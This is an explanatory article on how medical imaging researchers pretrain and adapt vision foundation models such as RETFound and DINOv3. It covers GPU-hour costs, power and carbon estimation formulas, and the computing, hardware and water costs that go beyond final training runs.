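# The cost of training large foundation models, and who can take part in medical AI research

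## What foundation models are and how medical researchers use them

A foundation model is a machine-learning model that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. The first stage, called pretraining, is costly, while adaptation usually takes far less computing. Medical researchers use vision foundation models, which take images as input, to grade eye disease from photographs of the retina, look for cancer in digitised tissue slides, and analyse X-rays and scans.

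The term "foundation model" comes from *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a Stanford University report by Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021). They chose the word "foundation" because such a model is unfinished by itself and serves as the base for other models. The underlying methods had existed for decades, but faster chips, network designs that could exploit them, and much more data had increased their scale. They also warned that building so much on one base is risky, because every adapted model inherits the flaws of the original.

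Before foundation models, most medical image systems were built for a single task. To detect glaucoma, a team collected photographs, had specialists label them, and trained a network on them. To detect diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to the retina, the team had to start again. Many teams started from a network already trained on ImageNet, a public collection of labelled everyday photographs, which reduced the work, but they still needed a good supply of medical labels. These are scarce because only experts can produce them and privacy rules limit who may see the images. *Beyond Natural-Image Foundation Models* (2026), which compares pretrained models on eye images, includes one public retinal collection of 81 photographs with hand-drawn outlines of lesions and another of 15 with outlined blood vessels. Hospitals, however, hold millions of unlabelled images.

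### From a retinal photograph to a diagnosis

Self-supervised learning trains a network on unlabelled images by giving it a task whose answers are already in the data, so nobody has to write labels. *Generative AI and foundation models in medical image* (Oda, 2025) gives an example from language, in which a network learns to restore the deleted end of the sentence "The capital of Aichi Prefecture is Nagoya City".

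Foundation models can also learn by filling in hidden parts of an image. *A foundation model for generalizable disease detection from retinal images* (Zhou, Chia and colleagues, 2023) describes RETFound, which was trained this way on photographs of the back of the eye, mostly from the records of Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. Software trims away the background, shrinks the photograph and takes a crop of 224 by 224 pixels. It cuts the crop into 196 squares of 16 by 16 pixels and hides three-quarters of them. One part of the network, the encoder, converts the 49 visible squares into lists of numbers. A smaller part, the decoder, uses those lists to guess the 147 missing squares. The training program compares the guess with the real photograph and adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that the next guess is slightly closer.

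One such adjustment improves the network very little, and training is expensive because it takes so many of them. Zhou and colleagues went through about 904,000 retinal photographs 800 times, which comes to more than 700 million reconstructions. By the end, the network could redraw the optic nerve and the large blood vessels from the quarter of the image that remained visible.

Reconstruction serves only to train the encoder, so the developers discard the decoder after pretraining. RETFound's encoder converts a complete photograph into a list of 1,024 numbers, called an embedding. The individual numbers have no agreed medical meaning, but if pretraining has gone well, photographs that resemble each other in medically relevant ways have similar embeddings.

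Suppose a hospital group has a thousand retinal photographs that its specialists have graded on the standard five-stage scale for diabetic retinopathy. The group passes each photograph through the encoder and trains a small classifier on the embeddings. The classifier takes the 1,024 numbers in an embedding and returns a probability for each stage, and the most probable stage becomes the diagnosis. In the simplest version, which researchers call linear probing, the classifier has one weight for each pairing of an embedding number with a stage, plus a constant for each stage, which makes 5,125 parameters in all. The encoder has about 303 million parameters, according to *When Do Domain-Specific Foundation Models Justify Their Cost?* (Isztl, Spitznagel and colleagues, 2025), so a thousand labelled photographs go much further towards training the classifier than they would towards training the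 encoder.

The group can also adjust the encoder. Full fine-tuning, which Zhou and colleagues used, changes all the weights using the labelled images. *Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (2025), a review of more than 150 studies, describes it as typically the most accurate form of adaptation but also the most demanding, because with too few labels the network learns quirks of the training images and does badly on new ones. Less demanding methods change only a small set of weights. With any of these methods, a model of RETFound's type needs a separate adaptation for each question. *VOLMO* (2026) compares RETFound with the paper's own newer eye model, which handles both images and text. The comparison required fine-tuning RETFound again for every eye condition and every task.

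In Zhou and colleagues' own tests, pretraining reduced the amount of labelled data needed, by an amount that varied with the task. RETFound outperformed networks with other kinds of pretraining at predicting heart failure within three years from a retinal photograph, using 10% of the labelled training data. For grading diabetic retinopathy, it needed 45% to 50% of the data to match its closest competitor.

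Pretraining did not remove the need for local labels, though. Zhou and colleagues scored their models by AUROC, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. After fine-tuning on a set of Indian photographs, RETFound scored 0.943 on other photographs from the same set and 0.738 on a French set. A hospital that downloads a classifier fine-tuned elsewhere may see a similar drop, so it has reason to adapt the classifier to its own patients, or at least test it on them.

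### GPUs and GPU hours

Nearly all the arithmetic in this process consists of multiplying large grids of numbers. Graphics processing units (GPUs), chips originally designed to draw images on a screen, suit this work because they perform thousands of small calculations at once. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of competing chips, attributes the dominance of GPUs as much to the software built for them as to their design.

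A GPU hour is one GPU in use for one hour, so ten GPUs running for a day make 240 GPU hours. The largest projects use far more. NVIDIA (2022), the main manufacturer of GPUs, gives the example of a language model that took 2,048 GPUs eight weeks to train, or about 2.75 million GPU hours.

GPU hours measure how long someone occupied the hardware, not how much calculation it did. A GPU that sits idle while images load from disk still adds to the total. For this reason, *A Scaling Study for fMRI Foundation Models* (2026), which trained models on recordings of brain activity, reports about 10,347 GPU hours for the study and a separate estimate of the calculation behind each model. Pretraining took 91.5% of those hours, and testing the models on particular tasks took the rest.

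A GPU hour also represents different amounts of computing on different chips. Most published figures for medical models refer to NVIDIA's A100 (2020) or its successor, the H100 (2022). The manufacturer's specifications give each chip's peak speed, which real programs seldom reach. *Performance and Power* (2024), a benchmark run partly on machines at the Jülich Supercomputing Centre in Germany, measured how fast various chips trained a language model in practice. The fastest was the GH200, which combines an H100-generation GPU with an ordinary processor. Chips can also be compared by what a shared computing service charges for their use. NeSI's *What Is an Allocation?* lists the charges of New Zealand's national research computing service.

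| Basis of comparison | A100 | H100 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed, trillion 16-bit operations per second (*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*) | 312 | about 990 | 3.2 |
| Measured speed in training a language model (*Performance and Power*) | 1 | up to 2.45 (GH200) | 2.45 |
| Charge per hour, in service units (NeSI) | 36 | 162 | 4.5 |
| Maximum power, watts (NVIDIA) | 400 | 700 | 1.75 |

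A job of 100 A100 hours would therefore take about 32 H100 hours if both chips ran at peak speed, and about 41 at the measured ratio. Neither answer is exact for a medical image model, since the speed-up depends on the program. Researchers who want a common scale still usually convert by peak speed. The computer vision paper *OneCanvas* (2026) converts the training times of competing models into "A100-equivalent" hours this way and warns that the results are not measured running times. The research group Epoch AI counts the world's stock of AI chips in "H100 equivalents", according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). A figure in GPU hours given without the type of chip could be off by a factor of two or three, and by more if the chip is older than the A100. Caltech charges its researchers twelve times as much for an hour on an H100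 as on a V100, the generation before the A100.

### Why slides and scans are demanding

Retinal photographs are fairly easy to shrink for use in a model. Those in one public collection measure 4,288 by 2,848 pixels, or about 12 million pixels each, and RETFound works from a reduced version with roughly 50,000. Shrinking an image that much loses fine detail but preserves the main structures of the retina.

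Pathologists cannot shrink their images so freely, because a diagnosis may depend on the shape of single cells. A whole-slide image is a digital scan of a thin section of tissue on a glass slide, and it can contain more than a billion pixels. That is difficult to process in one piece on current hardware, so researchers cut the image into tiles and pass them through the encoder one at a time. At 224 by 224 pixels a tile, a billion pixels make about 20,000 tiles, including blank glass. One patient's slide can therefore require as many passes through the encoder as 20,000 retinal photographs. The diagnosis usually applies to the whole slide, and nobody has marked which tiles show the disease, so a second network has to combine the tile embeddings into one answer. The pretraining collections are correspondingly large. *Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* lists one pathology model, Virchow,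 whose developers used two billion tiles from 1.5 million slides.

Computed tomography (CT) and magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) add a third dimension, which gives a model many more pieces of image to process. RETFound's encoder is a vision transformer, a type of network that relates every square of an image to every other square. It divides a 224-pixel crop into 196 squares, each 16 pixels on a side. A cube of the same width, divided into 16-pixel blocks, would have 2,744 blocks, or 14 times as many pieces and 196 times as many pairs to relate. Developers have often avoided this increase by feeding in flat slices, which loses how a structure continues from one slice to the next. Zhou and colleagues did this when they trained a second version of RETFound on optical coherence tomography, a scan that shows the layers of the retina in cross-section. They kept only the middle slice of each scan.

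### Three ways of taking part

A research group can work with foundation models at three levels, and the equipment it needs depends mainly on which level it chooses.

A research group can pretrain a model from random weights. The network starts out knowing nothing useful, so everything it learns has to come from the group's own images and computing. This requires a very large image collection, many data-centre GPUs with fast connections between them, engineers who can keep the system running for days or months, and enough spare capacity to try again after failed attempts. The advantage is that the group decides what goes into the model.

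A research group can continue training a model whose weights others have released for download. The most demanding way is to continue self-supervised learning on the group's own unlabelled images. Zhou and colleagues built RETFound this way, starting from the weights of a network pretrained on about 1.4 million everyday photographs. They also trained a version from random weights on retinal images alone. RETFound beat it on most tests, although the two were about level at predicting stroke in an outside group of patients. This approach still needs several data-centre GPUs and a large collection of images, which Zhou and colleagues note is often within reach only of large institutions. Fine-tuning the released model on a modest set of labelled images is less demanding, and a single ordinary GPU can be enough.

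A research group can also use a released model unchanged. It runs its images through the encoder once, stores the embeddings, and trains a small classifier on them. One GPU is enough to encode a moderate number of photographs, and an ordinary computer can train the classifier. Pathology slides need more time and storage because each is divided into many tiles, but pathology researchers still often leave the encoder unchanged, partly to save memory. Many models are available. *FOCUS* (2026), a benchmark for retinal photographs, names both eye models such as RETFound and general ones such as Meta's DINOv3.

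The drawback of the cheapest route is that the classifier can only use what the embedding contains, which depends on training images someone else chose. *Does DINOv3 Set a New Medical Vision Standard?* (2025) found DINOv3 competitive with medical models on chest X-rays but far behind specialist pathology models on tissue slides. RETFound's training images came mostly from patients in the United Kingdom, and a clinic elsewhere that uses the model unchanged cannot change that. A hospital loses little by leaving pretraining to others if released models serve most medical purposes well. Otherwise, the groups that can afford pretraining influence which diseases and patients the technology serves.

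## From GPU hours to electricity and carbon

Developers usually report the size of a training run in GPU hours. Estimating electricity use from GPU hours requires knowing how much power the hardware drew, and estimating greenhouse gas emissions also requires knowing how the electricity was generated. Developers seldom publish either, so outsiders use standard values. *The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data* (2026) describes most estimates of training emissions as a kind of reverse engineering.

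### The formula

The standard estimate multiplies four numbers:

emissions = GPU hours × power per GPU × PUE × carbon intensity

If power is in kilowatts and carbon intensity is in kilograms per kilowatt-hour, the result is in kilograms of CO2 equivalent, the amount of carbon dioxide that would have the same warming effect as all the greenhouse gases emitted. Because the formula multiplies its factors, a 20% error in any one of them causes a 20% error in the result.

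The GPU hours come from the developers' own records.

Estimates usually take the power per GPU from the manufacturer's data sheet, which lists the thermal design power, roughly the most that the chip will draw under sustained load. This figure is popular because anyone can look it up years later, when nobody can recover readings from the original run.

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data centre's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computers use. A PUE of 1.1 means that cooling, power conversion and other overheads add 10% to the computers' electricity use. The operator can calculate PUE from meter readings, and authors who don't have the operator's figure assume one. Recent papers use 1.04 for the LUMI supercomputer in Finland, 1.08 for MareNostrum 5 in Barcelona and 1.2 for a commercial data centre in Texas.

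Carbon intensity is the greenhouse gas emitted per kilowatt-hour of electricity, and it depends mainly on how much coal and gas power stations burn. Environmental agencies publish values for countries and regions (*Assessing the Energy and Carbon Emissions of Neural Speaker Verification Model*, 2026), and some electricity companies supply their own.

### Three vision models compared

Meta's general vision model DINOv3 comes in several sizes. The largest has 6.7 billion parameters, and its developers call it the 7B model. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, report that pretraining it took 61,440 H100 hours. They used 256 GPUs, so the run lasted about ten days. They assumed the chip's full rated power, a PUE of 1.1 and a carbon intensity of 0.385 kg per kilowatt-hour, which they give as the US average. The calculation goes as follows:

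- 61,440 hours × 0.7 kW = 43,008 kWh for the GPUs
- 43,008 kWh × 1.1 = 47,309 kWh, or about 47 megawatt-hours (MWh), for the data centre
- 47,309 kWh × 0.385 kg = 18,214 kg, or about 18 tonnes of CO2 equivalent

The DINOv3 paper makes the same calculation for DINOv2, the previous model in the series, and for MetaCLIP, another Meta model, which learns by matching images with their captions.

| Model | GPU hours | Chip | Rated power | Electricity | CO2 equivalent |
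|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 22,016 | A100 | 400 W | 9.7 MWh | 3.7 tonnes |
| DINOv3 | 61,440 | H100 | 700 W | 47 MWh | 18 tonnes |
| MetaCLIP | 368,640 | A100 | 400 W | 160 MWh | 62 tonnes |

These are estimates of what repeating each run would emit in a data centre with those characteristics, not records of what Meta's data centres emitted. Siméoni and colleagues fixed the PUE and the carbon intensity at values from an earlier paper on language models so that differences between rows would come from the training runs and not from their location. The table is therefore better for comparing models than for measuring actual emissions.

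MetaCLIP's position at the bottom of the table is surprising because its image encoder has about 1.8 billion parameters, roughly a quarter as many as DINOv3. MetaCLIP took six times as many GPU hours, but each hour is counted as using four-sevenths as much electricity because the A100 has a lower power rating. Its emissions are therefore about 3.4 times those of DINOv3.

The older chip explains part of the gap in hours. Judging by peak speed, the same work takes about 3.2 times as many hours on A100s, which leaves a factor of nearly two unexplained.

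The amount of data does not explain the rest of the difference, because the two networks processed similar amounts of image data. MetaCLIP processed 12.8 billion image-caption pairs during training and divided each image into 256 squares, which makes about 3.3 trillion squares. DINOv3's million steps of 4,096 images come to only 4.1 billion images, but its training took ten crops from each, two large and eight small. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) puts DINOv3's total at 3.9 trillion visual tokens, which are essentially image squares. DINOv3 is the larger network, so it needed more arithmetic for each square. MetaCLIP also has a text encoder to train, but that is smaller than its image encoder.

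The remaining difference is probably in how fully the two runs used their chips. DINOv2 is a useful check because its developers also used A100s. It is somewhat more than half the size of MetaCLIP's image encoder and processed about half as many tokens, so we would expect it to need about a third of the GPU hours, but it needed a seventeenth. Efficient software can affect the cost of training more than the number of parameters does.

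### Rated power and measured power

The power rating is the easiest factor for researchers to check, and Latif, Newkirk and colleagues at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States did so in *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (2024). They trained models on a server with eight H100s and metered the electricity at the rack, so their readings covered the server's ordinary processors, memory and fans as well as its GPUs. The manufacturer rates the whole server at 10.2 kW, but it never drew more than 8.5 kW, even in a test designed to push every component to its limit.

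The table below tests the formula against their results by comparing the metered electricity with GPU hours multiplied by the chip's 0.7 kW rating. The calculation omits PUE because the meter recorded only the server's electricity.

| Training run | GPU hours | GPUs busy, on average | Formula | Metered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier, 512 images per step | 214 | 36% | 150 kWh | 123 kWh |
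| Image classifier, 4,096 images per step | 42 | 77% | 29 kWh | 30 kWh |
| Language model with image input | 64 | 93% | 45 kWh | 62 kWh |

The formula's estimate is 22% too high for the first run, almost exact for the second and 28% too low for the third. The formula overestimates the GPUs' power use, because they draw less than their rating, but it leaves out the rest of the server. The overestimate is the larger error when the GPUs are mostly waiting, and the omission is larger when they are busy. In the second run, the two errors nearly cancelled.

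The first two runs also show why low power draw doesn't mean a run is efficient. Both trained the same classifier for the same number of passes through the data. The server drew about a quarter less power with small batches of images, but it took over 26 hours instead of five and used four times the electricity.

An estimate from the chip's rating can understate the power a server draws, although some researchers treat it as an upper limit. *Sustainable Open-Source AI Requires Tracking the Cumulative Footprint of Derivatives* (2026) does so because GPUs typically draw 60% to 80% of their rating, which is a fair argument for the GPUs alone but not for the servers that contain them. In *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models*, Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) combined the Brookhaven readings with others from runs on up to 64 servers. The most demanding runs averaged about 7.8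 kW per server, or 76% of the server's rating. Divided among eight GPUs, that is 0.97 kW each, well above the 0.7 kW in the usual formula.

DINOv3 is a large transformer trained on heavily loaded H100s, so the demanding test runs are the best guide to its power use. At 0.97 kW per GPU, with nothing else changed, its pretraining comes to 66 MWh and 25 tonnes of emissions. Using the server's full power rating would give 86 MWh and 33 tonnes, which is too high because no server in these tests came near that rating.

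Researchers without a meter on the rack can start from the GPUs' own power readings and add an allowance for everything else, but they disagree about its size. *Mapping the Schedule x Bit-Width Boundary in Sub-100M Quantisation-Aware Training* (2026), a study run on MareNostrum 5, uses 0.6 kW per H100 and adds 30%. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) add 74%, which also covers equipment outside the servers. Their totals imply that the GPUs themselves averaged about 0.63 kW, or 90% of their rating, in the final training runs of a language model. For DINOv3, the first method gives about 20 tonnes and the second about 28. All three approaches based on measured or typical power give more than the published 18 tonnes, so that figure is probably somewhat low for the grid it assumes.

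Newkirk and colleagues propose predicting a server's power from the amount of computation in each training step. Their predictions were off by about 11% on average for runs they had not used to develop the method, one of which trained a medical image model. Estimates based on the server's power rating were off by 27% to 37%.

### PUE and the grid

PUE matters less than power in modern data centres because its values are so similar. Using LUMI's PUE of 1.04 instead of 1.1 lowers DINOv3's emissions from 18 tonnes to 17, while using the Texas data centre's 1.2 raises them to 20.

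The choice of grid matters far more. The table below keeps DINOv3's 47 MWh fixed and changes only the carbon intensity.

| Electricity supply | kg CO2 equivalent per kWh | DINOv3 pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| River hydropower, as used by LUMI | 0.004 | 0.2 tonnes |
| A low-carbon grid | 0.056 | 2.6 tonnes |
| Austin Energy, Texas | 0.332 | 15.7 tonnes |
| US average, as Siméoni and colleagues assumed | 0.385 | 18.2 tonnes |
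| A grid that burns mostly coal (round figure) | 0.8 | 38 tonnes |

Coal power emits about 200 times as much carbon as hydropower for the same amount of electricity, whereas the dispute over power draw changes the emissions estimate by less than a factor of two.

These values differ in quality. Morrison and colleagues obtained the Austin figure from the data centre's operator and its electricity supplier, Austin Energy. The hydropower figure comes from *Pretraining Finnish ModernBERTs* (2025), a paper on Finnish language models trained on LUMI. It is the median of published estimates for hydropower plants on rivers, not a figure for the Finnish grid. The 0.056 comes from *Sustainability of TSFM Deployment and Pretraining* (2026), a study of forecasting models in which a measuring program applied that value. The coal figure is an illustrative assumption, and real coal-heavy grids fall above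 and below it.

It is also debatable whether a data centre that buys hydropower should use the carbon figure for hydropower. Its purchase may pay for clean electricity that would not otherwise exist. But if the dams would have run anyway, the data centre has only taken their output from other customers, who then use whatever else the grid supplies, so the grid's average better reflects the effect. If a paper reports its kilowatt-hours, readers can apply whichever figure they think is right.

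### How carbon estimates entered machine learning

Carbon estimates became a prominent topic in machine learning in 2019, when Strubell and colleagues published *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*. Their best-known figure was 626,000 pounds of CO2 equivalent (284 tonnes), which became famous through a comparison with cars, as it is about five times the lifetime emissions of a typical one. Taghavi, Hasanazde Bashkandi and colleagues (2026) still cite both the figure and the comparison in *MedicalRec*, a paper on choosing models for medical images.

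The figure was Strubell and colleagues' estimate of the emissions from a neural architecture search, an unusual kind of project in which a program tries out thousands of network designs to find a good one. Many later readers took it for the emissions from training a single ordinary model, which were far lower.

The estimate was also much too high for the search itself. In 2021, Patterson and colleagues at Google and the University of California, Berkeley, recalculated it using information about how Google had run the search, and arrived at 3.2 tonnes, 88 times less. Google's engineers had tested the candidate designs on a small version of the task, while Strubell and colleagues had assumed full-size training. Google's chips and data centre were also more efficient than the averages used in the original estimate. Strubell and colleagues' formula was sound, but they had no access to these details,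 and the error came from what they had to assume, above all about how much computing had taken place.

Some later researchers collected better data. Morrison and colleagues credit Dodge and colleagues (2022) with matching electricity readings to the carbon intensity of the local grid at short intervals, and Luccioni and colleagues (2022) with including the power that idle machines draw. Other researchers kept the simple formula and used conventional values for its uncertain terms. In its reports on the Llama language models, Meta assumes that every GPU draws its full rated power throughout, and the DINOv2 and DINOv3 estimates use the same assumption.

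### Measuring during training

A research group can avoid some of these assumptions by recording its electricity use while it trains a model. Several free programs do this, including CodeCarbon, CarbonTracker and Eco2AI. CarbonTracker's developers tested it on networks that outline structures in medical images.

The programs calculate energy use from the power sensor built into each GPU, which they read at short intervals. *BSTabDiff* (2026) describes the method, which is to multiply each power reading by the time until the next one and sum the results over the whole run. If a GPU draws 600 watts and the next reading comes two seconds later, the program adds a third of a watt-hour to the total. This method accounts for GPU behavior that the formula leaves out, such as the hours GPUs spend waiting for data.

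Other parts of the result may still be estimates. The forecasting study, for example, ran CodeCarbon on a virtual machine, a share of a larger computer that behaves like a separate one. The program could read the GPU's sensor but not the counters for the ordinary processor, so it estimated that part from the processor's rating. GPU sensors also don't measure the electricity used by fans, network equipment or cooling. These programs also have to look up a carbon intensity, as someone using the formula would. Eco2AI comes with a list of values for 365 regions.

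As a result, the programs can disagree. Taghavi and colleagues describe a comparison in which CarbonTracker reported lower power than the other tools for one of the networks. They also cite a review of tools for language processing that traced inconsistencies to the carbon intensities the tools used, the hardware they could read and their precision. A meter on the rack, like the one at Brookhaven, is more complete, but researchers who rent GPUs from a cloud company usually can't install one.

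Measurement tools such as CodeCarbon also have to run during training, so the formula is the only option for most published models. The two methods work best together, because a group that measures its own runs can publish both the kilowatt-hours and the GPU hours, and others can use the ratio to estimate similar runs on the same hardware.

### Eighteen tonnes in proportion

Morrison and colleagues used a US Environmental Protection Agency calculator to convert emissions into household electricity use. Their conversion works out to about five tonnes of emissions a year from the electricity used by an average US home. At that rate, DINOv3's 18 tonnes equal the emissions from a year's electricity for three or four homes, and the higher estimate of 25 tonnes equals those for five.

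Training large language models emits much more carbon. Morrison and colleagues estimated that the final training runs for Olmo 3, the Allen Institute for AI's family of 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter language models, took about 1.49 million H100 hours and emitted 647 tonnes. That is 36 times the published figure for DINOv3, but Morrison and colleagues included the electricity used by the rest of the servers, and Siméoni and colleagues did not. GPU hours give a fairer comparison because both teams used H100s, and Olmo 3 took 24 times as many as DINOv3.

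Meta reported that training the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 used 21.5 million kilowatt-hours of electricity and produced 8,930 tonnes of carbon emissions, according to *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (Wilson, Mair and colleagues, 2026). Those emissions are nearly 500 times DINOv3's.

A single pretraining run for a leading vision model therefore has a modest footprint by the standards of current AI. But the run is only a small part of the work that produced the model. Siméoni and colleagues estimate the footprint of the whole DINOv3 project at roughly 2,600 tonnes, more than 140 times as much as the single run.

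## Costs that the final training run leaves out

Siméoni and colleagues based their 2,600-tonne estimate on about 9 million GPU hours, the computing used for the whole project. The final training run for DINOv3's largest model took 61,440 of those hours, or about 0.7%. They compare the project's emissions to those of four or five return flights between Paris and New York in a full Boeing 777.

Siméoni and colleagues used the same formula and assumptions as for the final run, which give 2,668 tonnes for 9 million hours. They write that the total covers only the electricity for the GPUs and ignores cooling, manufacturing and disposal, but the PUE of 1.1 in their method already allows for cooling. Without that allowance the total would be 2,426 tonnes, which is further from the published figure, so the estimate probably does include some cooling. This discrepancy matters less than the uncertainty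 in the 9 million hours, which they call a rough estimate.

### Where the other hours went

Siméoni and colleagues don't break down the other 8.9 million hours, but they describe some of the work. To choose the training images, they trained a model on each of four candidate collections for 200,000 steps, a fifth of the full length. If those models were full size, the four runs together took about 49,000 GPU hours. After the main run, they trained the network further to restore fine detail and handle larger images. They then made a family of smaller models by distillation, in which a small model learns to copy a large one. They also trained a text encoder that matches captions to pictures, and a version of the model on satellite images.

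The later stages and the rest of the family probably account for little of the total. Even if they cost twice as much as the main run, the released models would make up only about 2% of the project. Most of the remainder presumably went on work that the paper doesn't describe, such as abandoned settings, failed runs and rejected versions.

One problem the team met shows why such trials can be expensive. The network kept improving at naming what was in a picture as training went on, but after about 200,000 steps it got worse at tasks that depend on local detail, such as outlining objects. The decline appeared only in long runs and in networks with more than about 300 million parameters, so a cheap test on a small network would have missed it. To correct it, the team pushed the relations between image squares back towards those in an earlier copy of the network. They then had to find out which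 copy to use. Copies from 100,000 and 200,000 steps worked about equally well, while one from a million steps worked less well.

Some design choices reduce the number of trial runs. Many developers lower the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the weights, on a schedule they must set before training starts. Siméoni and colleagues kept the rate constant after a short warm-up, so they didn't have to guess the best run length in advance.

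### How other projects compare

Language model developers have published the most detailed accounts. Morrison, Na and colleagues (2025), in *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models*, counted 813 development runs for a series of models at the Allen Institute for AI. Those runs emitted 159 tonnes and the final runs emitted 312 tonnes, so development accounted for about a third of the combined emissions.

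Morrison and colleagues put development at 82% of GPU hours for the institute's later Olmo 3 models. They describe this as a rise from about 50%, but the earlier share was about 41% by GPU hours and a third by emissions, so the rise was steeper. They attribute the increase to the number of training stages, since each stage needs its own trials. Development took 68.5% of the hours in pretraining and more than 91% in the later stages that teach a language model to follow instructions and reason. Vision encoders have few such stages, so the pretraining share is the better comparison for DINOv3. It implies a total of about 3.2 GPU hours for each GPU hour of final training.

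Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found a similar pattern in the accounts of three AI companies. They estimated that final runs accounted for 10% to 23% of what the companies spent on computing for research and development. The rest went on experiments at various scales, on generating training data and on models that the companies never released. They caution that the final runs' share of spending differs from their share of calculation, because GPUs spend more time idle during experiments, between runs and after failed jobs.

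Before large foundation models arrived, medical imaging researchers were already studying the resources used to choose a model. *Carbon Footprint of Selecting and Training Deep Learning Models* (Selvan, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2022) estimated the emissions of nnU-Net, a program that configures itself to outline structures in scans, on three datasets. In its standard form, nnU-Net trains several candidate networks, each on five different divisions of the data, and keeps the best. These networks were task-specific and far smaller than DINOv3, but training the ones that were discarded still used computing time and energy.

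A more recent health project, *OpenMHC* (Schuetz, Bai and colleagues, 2026), lists its exploratory work separately. It released recordings from the phones and watches of 11,894 people and rebuilt two foundation models that Apple and Google had kept private. Pretraining took about 3 GPU hours for one model and 45 for the other. The reported experiments took about 400 GPU hours, plus up to 1,000 for fine-tuning other models. Preliminary experiments and searches for good settings, none of which contributed to the reported results, took another 2,200. The team also tested Google's Gemini language models through a paid online service, which would have cost about $3,400 at list price. A research allocation covered that work, and the GPU-hour counts don't include it.

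Adapting an existing model can involve just as much trial and error. *Who Needs Labels?* (2026) describes a way to adapt DINOv3 using information that already accompanies an image, such as the angle of a chest X-ray. The chest X-ray work took 12,240 GPU hours in total, of which the final run took 920.

Two papers outside medicine also report computing beyond their published experiments. *Contrastive Image-Metadata Pre-Training for Materials Transmission Electron Microscopy* (2026) reports about 800 GPU hours for the published experiments and 1,500 for failed and exploratory runs. *IADR* (2026), a paper on simulating how curved boundaries move, reports in its conference checklist that the full project needed more than ten times as much computing as the published experiments.

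| Project | Final or reported runs, GPU hours | Project total, GPU hours | Total divided by final |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, largest model | 61,440 | about 9,000,000 | 146 |
| DINOv3 adapted to chest X-rays | 920 | 12,240 | 13 |
| DINOv3 adapted to all image types in the same paper | 4,947 | 34,673 | 7.0 |
| IADR | 284 | over 2,900 | over 10 |
| Olmo 3 | 1,485,000 | 8,335,000 | 5.6 |
| Microscopy model | 800 | 2,300 | 2.9 |
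| OpenMHC | up to 1,400 | up to 3,600 | 2.6 |
| Earlier Allen Institute models | about 970,000 | 1,650,000 | 1.7 |

DINOv3's ratio of 146 is about ten times the next highest, so multiplying another model's published GPU hours by 146 would be a mistake. Part of the gap comes from differences in what each team counts as final. The Olmo 3 figure includes every released model, while the DINOv3 figure covers only one stage of one model. The microscopy project's ratio is 2.9 if all the published experiments count as final, but 24 if only the 96 GPU hours for its main image encoder do. OpenMHC's ratio would be 75 if only its two pretraining runs counted. A comparison study may have no single final run. In *A Scaling Study for fMRI Foundation Models*, pretraining and testing on the largest collection of recordings took 46% of the GPU hours, and the smaller collections and other experiments took the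 rest.

Some published totals are also ambiguous. *FoMoH* (2025), which compares foundation models for health records, lists pretraining times that add up to about 274 hours on a server with four H100s. Including earlier versions of the models, it reports a total of about 1,400 "compute hours". That is about five times the listed time if a compute hour means an hour on the server. If it means a GPU hour, and every run used all four GPUs, the total is about 1.3 times the GPU hours for the listed runs.

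The evidence suggests that projects commonly use several times the computing of their final runs, and sometimes more than ten times, but no single multiplier can convert a published training cost into a project total. The table includes only projects whose developers kept records and chose to publish them, so these projects may not be representative.

### Making the hardware

Embodied emissions come from manufacturing, transporting and disposing of hardware, and the standard formula for training emissions leaves them out. To charge a training run for its share, researchers spread the emissions from making a GPU over the hours in its working life. Morrison and colleagues did this in 2025 with a figure from an earlier study, because NVIDIA had not published one for its GPUs. Applied to DINOv3, the calculation goes as follows:

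- 3,700 kg for a server ÷ 8 GPUs = 463 kg per GPU
- 463 kg ÷ 35,040 hours in four years = 0.013 kg per GPU hour
- 0.013 kg × 61,440 GPU hours = about 800 kg for the final run

Embodied emissions add 4% to the 18 tonnes published for training DINOv3. At the same rate, they would come to about 117 tonnes for the whole project. For Olmo 3, Morrison and colleagues estimate embodied emissions at 172 of 4,251 tonnes, also 4%.

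The hourly rate assumes that each GPU runs around the clock for four years. If a university's GPUs are idle half the time, each hour of use should cost twice as much. Replacing the machines after three years instead of four would raise the rate by a third. The server cost is also uncertain, and the calculation leaves out the cost of the data centre building.

Embodied emissions make up a larger share of the total where electricity is clean. If DINOv3's final run used river hydropower, its electricity would emit about 0.2 tonnes, and making the hardware would account for another 0.8 tonnes, or four-fifths of the total. A group that already uses low-carbon power can therefore cut its emissions more by keeping its GPUs busy and in service longer than by finding a cleaner grid.

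### Water

Some data centres evaporate water to carry away the heat from training, and power stations lose water while generating the electricity. Researchers estimate the total by multiplying the data centre's electricity use by the litres lost per kilowatt-hour at each site, then adding the two results.

The Texas data centre where Olmo 3 was trained recirculates its cooling water, so Morrison and colleagues count no water loss there. They count a loss of 1.29 litres per kilowatt-hour at the power stations. On that basis, developing Olmo 3 consumed about 15.9 million litres of water, as much as an average person in the United States uses in 140 years. Making the hardware added only 40,000 litres.

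Siméoni and colleagues do not report water use for DINOv3. At the Texas rate, the 47 MWh for its final run would take about 61,000 litres of water, roughly half a year's use by one American. The whole project would take about 8.9 million litres, or nearly 80 years' use. Both figures would be higher in a data centre that cools by evaporation.

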